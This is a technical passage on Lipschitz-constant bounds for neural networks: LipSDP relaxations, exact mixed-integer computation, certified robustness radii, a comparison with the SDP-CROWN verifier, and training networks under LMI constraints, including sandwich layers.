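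The bounds converge to the formal Lipschitz constant as the degree of the polynomials increases. But the matrix in the second-order relaxation has one row for every product of up to two variables. The MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons needs 600 variables after the input is reduced. Its LipSDP matrix has 600 rows, while its second-order matrix has 180,901 rows and takes about 260 gigabytes to store densely.

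According to Hashemi and colleagues, Latorre and co-authors used polynomial optimisation to obtain local bounds for networks with smooth activations, and Tong Chen and co-authors (2020) extended it to ReLU by describing the slopes with polynomial constraints. For a neuron with input $v$ and slope $s$, such a description is

$$s(s-1)=0,\qquad(2s-1)\,v\ge0 ,$$

which forces $s=1$ for positive $v$ and $s=0$ for negative $v$. Because $v$ includes the bias, such a relaxation can also exclude slope patterns that no input produces. Both methods rely on sparse weights to keep the programs small, since a neuron with few incoming connections appears in few products. Fully connected layers do not have this structure.

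The complete set of ReLU constraints from Vahedi Noori and colleagues can also reduce the gap, but it too is practical only for a few neurons at a time.

### Keeping both inputs in the program

The incremental constraints involve only differences between two inputs $x$ and $y$. A single LMI can instead include two full copies of the network, one evaluated at $x$ and the other at $y$, and use any constraints that hold for each copy separately. Adding an entry equal to 1 to the vector of unknowns lets the LMI include the biases.

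Take $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$ but has a LipSDP bound of 2. Write $p$ and $q$ for the two neuron outputs at a single input. They satisfy

$$p(p-x)=0,\qquad q(q+x)=0,\qquad pq\ge0,\qquad(p-x)(q+x)\ge0 .$$

The last two hold because none of the four factors is ever negative. Multiplying out shows that

$$(p-q-x)^2=p(p-x)+q(q+x)-pq-(p-x)(q+x)\le0 ,$$

so $f(x)=x$. Imposing these constraints on both copies and choosing large enough multipliers certifies every bound above 1. The S-procedure is the same as before, but it now has facts to work with that disappear when one subtracts the two copies.

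The extra information makes the program larger, because the matrix has about twice as many rows and each product of two neurons' constraints needs its own multiplier. With 500 hidden neurons, each copy has 124,750 pairs, so a practical program would have to use only some of them.

### Exact computation

For a ReLU network on a bounded region, mixed-integer programming can remove both losses. Each neuron whose input ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$ gets a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1. The constraints

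$$w\ge0,\qquad w\ge v,\qquad w\le us,\qquad w\le v-l(1-s)$$

then force its output $w$ to equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$. The same variables are the slopes in the Jacobian, so the solver maximises the gain only over patterns that some input produces. Fixed neurons need no variable, and narrower ranges therefore help here too.

Jordan and Dimakis solve problems of this kind with their method LipMIP. For the 1-norm and the maximum norm, the program has only linear constraints apart from the 0–1 variables. The Euclidean norm adds quadratic terms. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) adds each layer's activation regions as constraints and derives equivalent programs with quadratic constraints. Their values equal the true Lipschitz constant if the network is in general position, which roughly means that the kinks of different neurons do not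 coincide in a degenerate way.

Some such condition is necessary because a neuron with input exactly zero may take either slope. Near $x=0$, the function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

is constant. At $x=0$, however, the last two neurons both have input zero. If the program gives both the slope 0, it finds a gain of 1 that no pair of nearby inputs has.

Branch and bound reaches the answer by choosing a neuron of unknown state and computing one bound for the inputs where it is on and another for those where it is off. If the whole region is convex, the larger bound is valid throughout it, because the segment between any two inputs can be cut where it crosses from one part to the other. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$, a single cut at $x=0$ is enough. The second neuron is off for $x\ge0$ and the first is off for $x\le0$, so the LMI for each half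 certifies a bound of 1, which therefore holds for all inputs.

Branch and bound, unlike a search for steep inputs, gives a valid upper bound at every stage, so one can stop early. Xu and Sivaranjani cite work by Bhowmick and co-authors that partitions the input region this way, and note that the approach can be combined with other bounding methods. In the worst case, $k$ unknown neurons still lead to $2^k$ cases. Hashemi and colleagues compared their bounds with LipMIP only on small networks because mixed-integer programs quickly become intractable.

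### Deciding whether to tighten

It helps to know how much a tighter method could improve the bound before spending more computation on one. This requires a good lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

1. Search for the steepest input. For smooth activations, run gradient ascent on the largest singular value of the Jacobian from many starting points. This fails for ReLU, because the Jacobian is constant on each linear piece and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Maximise the ratio $\|f(x)-f(y)\|/\|x-y\|$ over pairs of inputs instead, and then compute the Jacobian near the best pair.
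2. Check the result. Automatic differentiation can return a false Jacobian where a ReLU's input is exactly zero, as in the constant function above. Move the point slightly, or confirm the gain with two actual inputs. If the certificate is local, keep the search inside its region.
3. Divide the certified bound by the lower bound. No valid method can reduce the certified bound by more than this ratio. For the MNIST network with 16 hidden neurons described earlier, the ratio was 1.000, so tightening was pointless. For the deepest network in the same experiments it was 7.4, which leaves room for improvement but does not prove that any exists.
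4. Compare both numbers with the value the application needs. If the lower bound is already above it, no certificate can succeed, and one has to retrain the network or choose a smaller region. Tightening is worth trying only if the required value lies between the two bounds.

A second search helps to choose the remedy. It starts from a random slope pattern, changes one neuron's slope at a time to whichever end of its interval gives the larger $\|W^\ell D_\ell\cdots D_1W^0\|$, and stops when no single change increases the norm. This gives a lower bound on the formal Lipschitz constant. If the lower bound is close to the LipSDP bound, the relaxation gap is small, and only methods that take the biases into account can help. The next step that takes the least computation is then a local bound, followed by branching on the neurons that remain unknown. If the lower bound is far below the LipSDP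 bound, either the relaxation gap is large or the search has missed the worst pattern. Repeating the search from other starting patterns takes much less computation than a second-order relaxation.

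## Using the inequality for robustness guarantees and for training

For a classifier, a certified Lipschitz bound and the gap between the two highest scores together determine a perturbation size below which the prediction cannot change. The LMI can also serve as a constraint during training, so that the trained network has a certified bound.

### The certified radius of a classifier

A classifier has one output, or score, per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it predicts class $i$ at the input $x$. Its score margin is

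$$m=f_i(x)-\max_{j\ne i}f_j(x).$$

The lead of class $i$ over class $j$ is $(e_i-e_j)^\top f$, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th unit vector. An input change $\delta$ changes the scores by at most $\|\Delta f\|\le L\|\delta\|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it changes the lead by at most $\|e_i-e_j\|\,\|\Delta f\|\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

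The right-hand side is the certified radius. The factor $\sqrt2$ accounts for the worst case, in which one score falls and the other rises by the same amount.

Doubling all the output layer's weights and biases doubles both $m$ and $L$ and leaves the radius unchanged, so a small $L$ alone does not indicate how robust a classifier is. If the bound is local, holding only within distance $r$ of $x$, the certified radius is the smaller of $r$ and $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$.

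Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and three classes:

$$W^0=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^1=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad b^0=0,\qquad b^1=\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

At $x=(1.5,\,1)$ the scores are 4, 3 and 2, so the network predicts class 1 with margin 1. The norm product gives $L\le\sqrt8$. Both neurons are active at $x$, so the Jacobian there is $W^1$, whose norm is also $\sqrt8$. Hence $L=\sqrt8$, and the certified radius is $1/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt8)=0.25$.

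### One certificate for each pair of classes

This radius is too small even though $L$ is exact. The gain of $\sqrt8$ comes from moving $x_1$, which raises the first two scores equally and leaves class 1's lead over class 2 unchanged.

The remedy is to certify the leads themselves. Let $w_i$ be the $i$-th row of $W^\ell$. The lead $f_i-f_j$ is the output of the same network with the single row $w_i-w_j$ in place of $W^\ell$, so LipSDP gives it a bound $L_{ij}$ of its own. The prediction then cannot change as long as

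$$\|\delta\|<\min_{j\ne i}\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{L_{ij}} .$$

In the example, the row differences are $(0,2)$ for classes 1 and 2 and $(2,0)$ for classes 1 and 3. Both bounds are 2. The leads are 1 and 2, so the radius is $\min(1/2,\,2/2)=0.5$, twice the previous value. This radius is exact because the first two classes tie at the input $(1.5,\,0.5)$.

The pairwise radius is never smaller than the general one if LipSDP is solved to its optimum for every pair. Suppose $T$ and $\rho$ satisfy the LMI for the whole network. Since $\|e_i-e_j\|^2=2$,

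$$(w_i-w_j)^\top(w_i-w_j)\preceq2\,W^{\ell\top}W^\ell ,$$

and so $2T$ and $2\rho$ satisfy the LMI for the pair. Hence $L_{ij}\le\sqrt2\,L$. The two radii agree only if this holds with equality for the class that sets the limit. That class need not be the runner-up, since a class with a lower score may have a larger $L_{ij}$.

Each lead, meaning the difference between two class scores, is a single output, so for a network with one hidden layer the relaxation gap is at most 1.253 and the faster semidefinite program with one row per neuron applies. Each pair of classes needs its own program. Ten classes need 45 programs, which is manageable, but a thousand classes need almost half a million.

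One set of multipliers can also serve all pairs at once, just as it gives a separate bound for each output. With $S_\ell$ from the elimination recursion and $G=W^\ell S_\ell^{-1}W^{\ell\top}$,

$$\rho_{ij}=G_{ii}+G_{jj}-2G_{ij}$$

is a certified squared bound for $f_i-f_j$. In the example, $\Lambda_1=I$ gives $S_1=I$ and $G=W^1W^{1\top}$, so $\rho_{12}=5+5-6=4$ and $\rho_{13}=5+1-2=4$, as before. For other networks these bounds can be looser than those from separate programs, but they never exceed $\sqrt2$ times the bound the same multipliers give for the whole network.

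### LipSDP against a verifier that checks one input at a time

A verifier addresses a narrower problem. Given one input and one radius, it tries to prove that every lead stays positive within that radius of the input. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared LipSDP with several verifiers, including the paper's own.

Most scalable verifiers use bound propagation. They work backwards through the network to construct a linear function $g^\top x+h$ that lies below the lead throughout the region. The standard construction encloses a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ in a box, whose corners are $\sqrt n\,r$ from the centre for $n$ inputs ($28r$ for MNIST). SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes $g$ but computes the offset $h$ for the ball itself, using a small semidefinite relaxation that has a closed-form solution and adds one parameter per layer. For $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the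 unit disc, the box gives the lower bound $-\frac12x_1-\frac12x_2-1$, and SDP-CROWN raises the offset from $-1$ to $-0.707$. The method also needs a ball around the neuron inputs of every layer, with a radius computed from a Lipschitz bound, either a norm product or a tighter one such as LipSDP.

The experiments tested nine ReLU networks on 200 test images each. The table gives the percentage of images for which a method proved that the classification stays correct everywhere within the stated radius. The last column gives an upper limit on this percentage, found by searching for adversarial examples. LipSDP times are totals for computing the constant, while SDP-CROWN times are averages per image.

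| Network | Radius | Norm product | LipSDP, two-layer pieces | LipSDP, undivided | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 29 | 29.5 (19 s) | 30.5 (62 s) | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 54 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 77.5 | 78 (875 s) | 78.5 (0.9 h) | 81.5 (12 s) | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 77 | – | – | 79.5 (88 s) | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 39 | 39 (1.7 h) | – | 49 (12 s) | 55.5 |
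| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 33 | – | – | 49.5 (16 s) | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 36.5 | 37 (0.5 h) | 38.5 (1 h) | 42.5 (10 s) | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 33 | 33.5 (1.2 h) | – | 43.5 (9 s) | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 39.5 | 39.5 (1.9 h) | – | 46 (25 s) | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 47.5 | – | – | 63.5 (73 s) | 72.5 |

SDP-CROWN certified more images than LipSDP on every network where both ran. A dash means the method would have taken too long. Undivided LipSDP was practical for only three of the nine networks.

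On the smallest network, however, SDP-CROWN was not the strongest verifier. Three methods that split the problem into cases certified between 36% and 41% of the images. A full semidefinite relaxation for each image certified 53%, almost the upper limit, but took 0.3 hours per image. Ordinary bound propagation did badly on the larger networks. On the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network, for example, the bound-propagation verifier α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images, compared with 47.5% for the norm product.

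The gap between LipSDP and the norm product is larger for ordinary networks than for those in the table. Chiu and colleagues retrained every network in the table with a penalty on the spectral norms of its weight matrices, to make it 1-Lipschitz. Such training tends to produce weights for which the norm product is already fairly tight, so LipSDP can improve on it only a little. It also lowers accuracy. The fully connected MNIST network classified only 79% of test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks of similar size reach about 97%.

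### What a global bound offers

In the table, the faster method depends on the number of inputs. On the fully connected network, LipSDP takes as long as SDP-CROWN does for 25 images. On CNN-C, it takes as long as SDP-CROWN does for 360. For 10,000 images, SDP-CROWN would need about seven hours on the fully connected network, where LipSDP needs a minute, and about 28 hours on CNN-C, where LipSDP needs an hour.

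Once $L$ is known, computing a certified radius for any new input takes one evaluation of the network, a subtraction and a division. A deployed system can therefore attach a certified radius to every prediction as it makes it. This calculation gives the radius directly, whereas a verifier has to repeat its calculation at several radii to find the largest one it can prove.

A global bound can also be used in a larger proof, such as one about a feedback loop. For a system $z_{k+1}=Az_k+Bf(z_k)$ with a network $f$ in the loop, the small-gain test uses only the bound $\|\Delta f\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta z\|^2$ and looks for a positive definite matrix $P$ that makes the distance $\Delta z^\top P\Delta z$ between any two motions shrink at every step. This discards the sign of the network's response. For $z_{k+1}=-0.5z_k+0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_k)$, the slope always lies between $-0.5$ and $0.3$, so the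 motions converge, but the small-gain test fails because $0.5+0.8>1$. An LMI that combines the neuron's own constraint with the system's equations proves convergence. In their paper on feedback systems, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated spacecraft docking problem, where a tanh network with two layers of 256 neurons corrects a linear controller and each thruster's gain may be off by 5%. They bounded the factor by which a thrust disturbance can affect the relative position and velocity. The full LMI gave a bound of 1.15, the best small-gain test gave 1.79, and their own scalable method, described earlier, gave 1.23 at best.

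### Why training under the LMI is harder

In training, the weights, $\rho$ and the multipliers are all unknown, so the LMI contains products of two unknowns, such as $TW^0$. The set of admissible weights is then not convex.

One neuron with input weight $w_0$, output weight $w_1$ and slope bounds $[0,1]$ shows the problem. A multiplier that certifies $L=1$ exists exactly when $|w_0w_1|\le1$. The pairs $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ both qualify, but their average $(5.05,\,5.05)$ has a bound of 25.5. For a fixed multiplier $t>0$, the LMI reduces to

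$$t^2w_0^2+w_1^2\le2t ,$$

which describes an ellipse and its interior. This set is convex, and it lies inside the region $|w_0w_1|\le1$ and touches its boundary. But a single ellipse covers only part of the region. With $t=1$ it is a disc of radius $\sqrt2$, which excludes $(10,\,0.1)$. With $t=0.01$ it includes that pair and excludes $(0.1,\,10)$.

For whole networks too, if $\alpha=0$ and $T$ is fixed, a Schur complement makes the LMI linear in $\rho$ and all the weights. If $\alpha>0$, the term $-2\alpha\beta\,W^{0\top}TW^0$ makes the constraint nonconvex. Pauli and colleagues therefore set $\alpha=0$ throughout, which is valid for leaky ReLU but makes the bound somewhat looser. If $\alpha<0$, as with GELU, the term has the opposite sign, and a further Schur complement makes the constraint linear.

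### Alternating between the loss and the LMI

The training loss is not convex, and practitioners minimise it by gradient descent, whereas the LMI needs a semidefinite solver. Pauli and colleagues keep the two apart with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), whose multipliers are unrelated to those in $T$. The method keeps two copies of the weights, $W$ and $\bar W$, and gradually forces them to agree. After ordinary training, LipSDP on the trained network supplies $T$, and the method repeats three steps:

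1. Update $W$ by gradient descent on the training loss plus a penalty on $W-\bar W$.
2. Update $\bar W$ and $\rho$ by solving a semidefinite program that minimises $\mu\rho$ plus the same penalty subject to the LMI. The number $\mu$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.
3. Update the ADMM multipliers, which raises the price of any remaining difference between the copies.

A second version fixes $\rho$ at a desired value instead of minimising it. The guarantee then holds after every round, but only for the copy $\bar W$, so anyone who deploys $W$ has to certify it separately.

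On MNIST, with images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels and one hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons, ordinary training reached 96.65% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 96.6. The alternating scheme lowered the bound to 8.74 and still reached 96.45%. Penalising the squared weights gave a similar bound, 9.49, but only 90.58% accuracy. Although the alternating scheme lowered the bound by a factor of eleven, the certified radii may have grown by less than that, because the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.09 to 0.20, which suggests smaller margins.

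The alternating scheme took 43 minutes, compared with less than one minute for ordinary training. According to Yin and Lesage-Landry, it is also not guaranteed to converge. Their alternative applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. It starts from a trained network and fixes which training inputs activate each neuron, as well as the output weights and $T$. With these fixed, the predictions on the training data are linear in the remaining weights, so minimizing a squared-error loss with a penalty on $\rho$ becomes a convex problem. The solution's objective value is no higher than the starting network's, and repeating the process never raises it. The result may still not be the best network overall, because the fixed choices may be poor.

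### Building the LMI into the weights

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, write the weights as a function of free parameters so that every choice of parameters satisfies the LMI for a prescribed $L$. Ordinary gradient descent on these parameters then trains the network without imposing the LMI as a constraint or solving a semidefinite program.

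The idea is that any matrix of the form $PP^\top$ is positive semidefinite. For slope bounds $[0,1]$ the LMI requires a block-tridiagonal matrix to be positive semidefinite, and its diagonal blocks have to be diagonal matrices because they contain the multipliers. Wang and Manchester choose $P$ with blocks $\Psi_kA_k$ on the diagonal and $-\Psi_kB_k$ just below it, where $\Psi_k$ is a positive diagonal matrix and

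$$A_kA_k^\top+B_kB_k^\top=I .$$

The diagonal blocks of $PP^\top$ are then $\Psi_k^2$, as required, and $\frac L2\Psi_k^2$ is the multiplier matrix $T_k$ of hidden layer $k$. Matching the other blocks gives the weights

$$W^{k-1}=2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}\qquad(k=1,\dots,\ell+1),$$

with $A_0=I$, $\Psi_0=\sqrt{L/2}\,I$ and $\Psi_{\ell+1}=\sqrt{2/L}\,I$ at the two ends.

It remains to produce matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ with the stated property from unrestricted numbers. The Cayley transform does this. For any square matrix $X$ and any matrix $Y$ with the same number of columns, put $Z=X-X^\top+Y^\top Y$. Then

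$$A^\top=(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z),\qquad B^\top=-2Y(I+Z)^{-1}$$

satisfy $AA^\top+BB^\top=I$. The main extra computation is one matrix inverse per layer.

For a network with one neuron, $A_1=\cos\theta$ and $B_1=\sin\theta$ for some angle $\theta$, and $B_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The formula gives

$$w_0=\frac{\sqrt{2L}\,\sin\theta}{\psi},\qquad w_1=\sqrt{2L}\;\psi\,B_2\cos\theta,\qquad w_0w_1=L\,B_2\sin2\theta .$$

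So $|w_0w_1|\le L$ for every choice of parameters, and $\psi$ shifts magnitude between the two layers. Because the multiplier changes along with the weights, the earlier ellipses no longer restrict them. Wang and Manchester prove that, in general, a network satisfies the LMI if and only if its weights have this form, so the parameterisation is no more restrictive than LipSDP.

Regrouping the factors turns the network into a chain of what they call sandwich layers,

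$$h_{\rm out}=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\varphi\bigl(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\rm in}+b\bigr),$$

each with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The proof is short. Let $h$ be the difference between two layer inputs, $w$ the difference between the activation outputs and $q=B^\top\Psi w$. The neuron constraints with weights $\Psi^2$ give $\|\Psi w\|^2\le\sqrt2\,q^\top h$. Therefore

$$\|\Delta h_{\rm out}\|^2=2\|\Psi w\|^2-2\|q\|^2\le2\sqrt2\,q^\top h-2\|q\|^2=\|h\|^2-\|h-\sqrt2\,q\|^2\le\|h\|^2 .$$

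SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), which Araujo and co-authors introduced in 2023, apply the same principle to residual networks. Such a layer computes

$$h(x)=x-2VQ^{-1}\varphi(V^\top x+b),$$

where $V$ is free and $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with $Q\succeq V^\top V$. With $v=V^\top\Delta x$ and $w$ for the activation difference,

$$\|\Delta h\|^2\le\|\Delta x\|^2-4\,w^\top Q^{-1}(v-w)\le\|\Delta x\|^2 ,$$

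so $Q^{-1}$ contains the multipliers. Each layer satisfies its own small LMI. To get a bound $L$ other than 1, one rescales the input or output, but this does not reach every residual layer that satisfies the LMI for that $L$.

### How the layers perform

Wang and Manchester first fitted networks to a square wave, because fitting its jumps closely requires the steepest slope the Lipschitz bound allows. They searched for the largest ratio of output change to input change and divided it by the imposed bound. The comparison included orthogonal weight matrices and almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), which rescale each weight matrix so that its norm is at most 1.

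| Imposed bound $L$ | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

The sandwich network with $L=1$ had a norm product of 65.9. Any method that limits the norm product to 1 would have excluded it, although its true Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

The parameterisation extends to circular convolutions, where a Fourier transform breaks the large matrix inverse into many small ones. This makes image classifiers with millions of parameters practical. On CIFAR-100, an epoch took 19 seconds for the smallest sandwich network and 20 seconds for an orthogonal network of the same size. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 24.7% at radius 36/255, compared with 23.0% for the largest SLL network,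 which had 1.1 billion parameters. On CIFAR-100, the sandwich network reached 35.3%, and an SLL network nine times its size reached 36.5%.

### A norm product that wins in training

Kuang and colleagues challenge the assumption that a tighter bound improves training. They use a penalty method during training to enforce a limit on the norm product. Their networks also use a different kind of activation, which maps each neuron input $v$ to two outputs, $\lambda\cos(v/\lambda)$ and $\lambda\sin(v/\lambda)$, with a trainable scale $\lambda>0$.

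This choice removes several causes of looseness. Since $\sin^2+\cos^2=1$, the pair of outputs responds to a small change in $v$ with gain exactly 1 everywhere, so there are no dead neurons. Biases are unnecessary, because a sum of shifted sines of the same input is a weighted sum of one cosine and one sine:

$$w_1\sin(x+b_1)+w_2\sin(x+b_2)=a\cos x+c\sin x .$$

If the two terms on the left cancel, $a$ and $c$ are both zero. The cancellation can then be seen in the weights, but a bound that ignores biases would not account for it. The trainable scales serve the same purpose as the diagonal rescaling that improves the norm product of an ordinary network.

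Kuang and colleagues compared this method with sandwich layers, AOL, SLL and another residual design, convex potential layers. In classification, it reached a lower cross-entropy than the others for most of the Lipschitz bounds they tested. They also trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, constrained so that the map never increases distances in a learned norm. Their method had the lowest reconstruction error at every code size, 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the standard linear method.

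The result shows that a bound can be loose for arbitrary weights and still work well as a training constraint. The optimiser searches only networks that satisfy the constraint, and it can converge to ones for which the bound is nearly tight. At a fixed $L$, lower cross-entropy generally means larger margins and therefore larger certified radii, but the average loss does not determine how many inputs are certified at a given radius.

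Every ReLU network whose norm product is at most $L$ also satisfies the LMI for $L$, so sandwich layers of the same widths can represent it. With the same activation and perfect optimisation, their training loss would be no higher. The advantage must therefore come from the new activation, which lies outside the class that sandwich layers cover, or from easier optimisation. It does not show that the norm product is the better constraint for ReLU networks.

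For cosine–sine networks, the LMI provides little benefit because the natural constraint for one neuron, $(\Delta\cos v)^2+(\Delta\sin v)^2\le\Delta v^2$, leads to the rescaled norm product. Treating the two outputs as separate activations with slopes in $[-1,1]$ would give a looser bound. It would certify only $\sqrt2$ for the map $v\mapsto(\cos v,\sin v)$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

None of this can be used to certify an existing ReLU, tanh or GELU network, because changing the activation changes the function. The weights of such a network were not chosen to keep its norm product small, and on the trained networks measured earlier, the norm product was up to several thousand times larger than the semidefinite bound.
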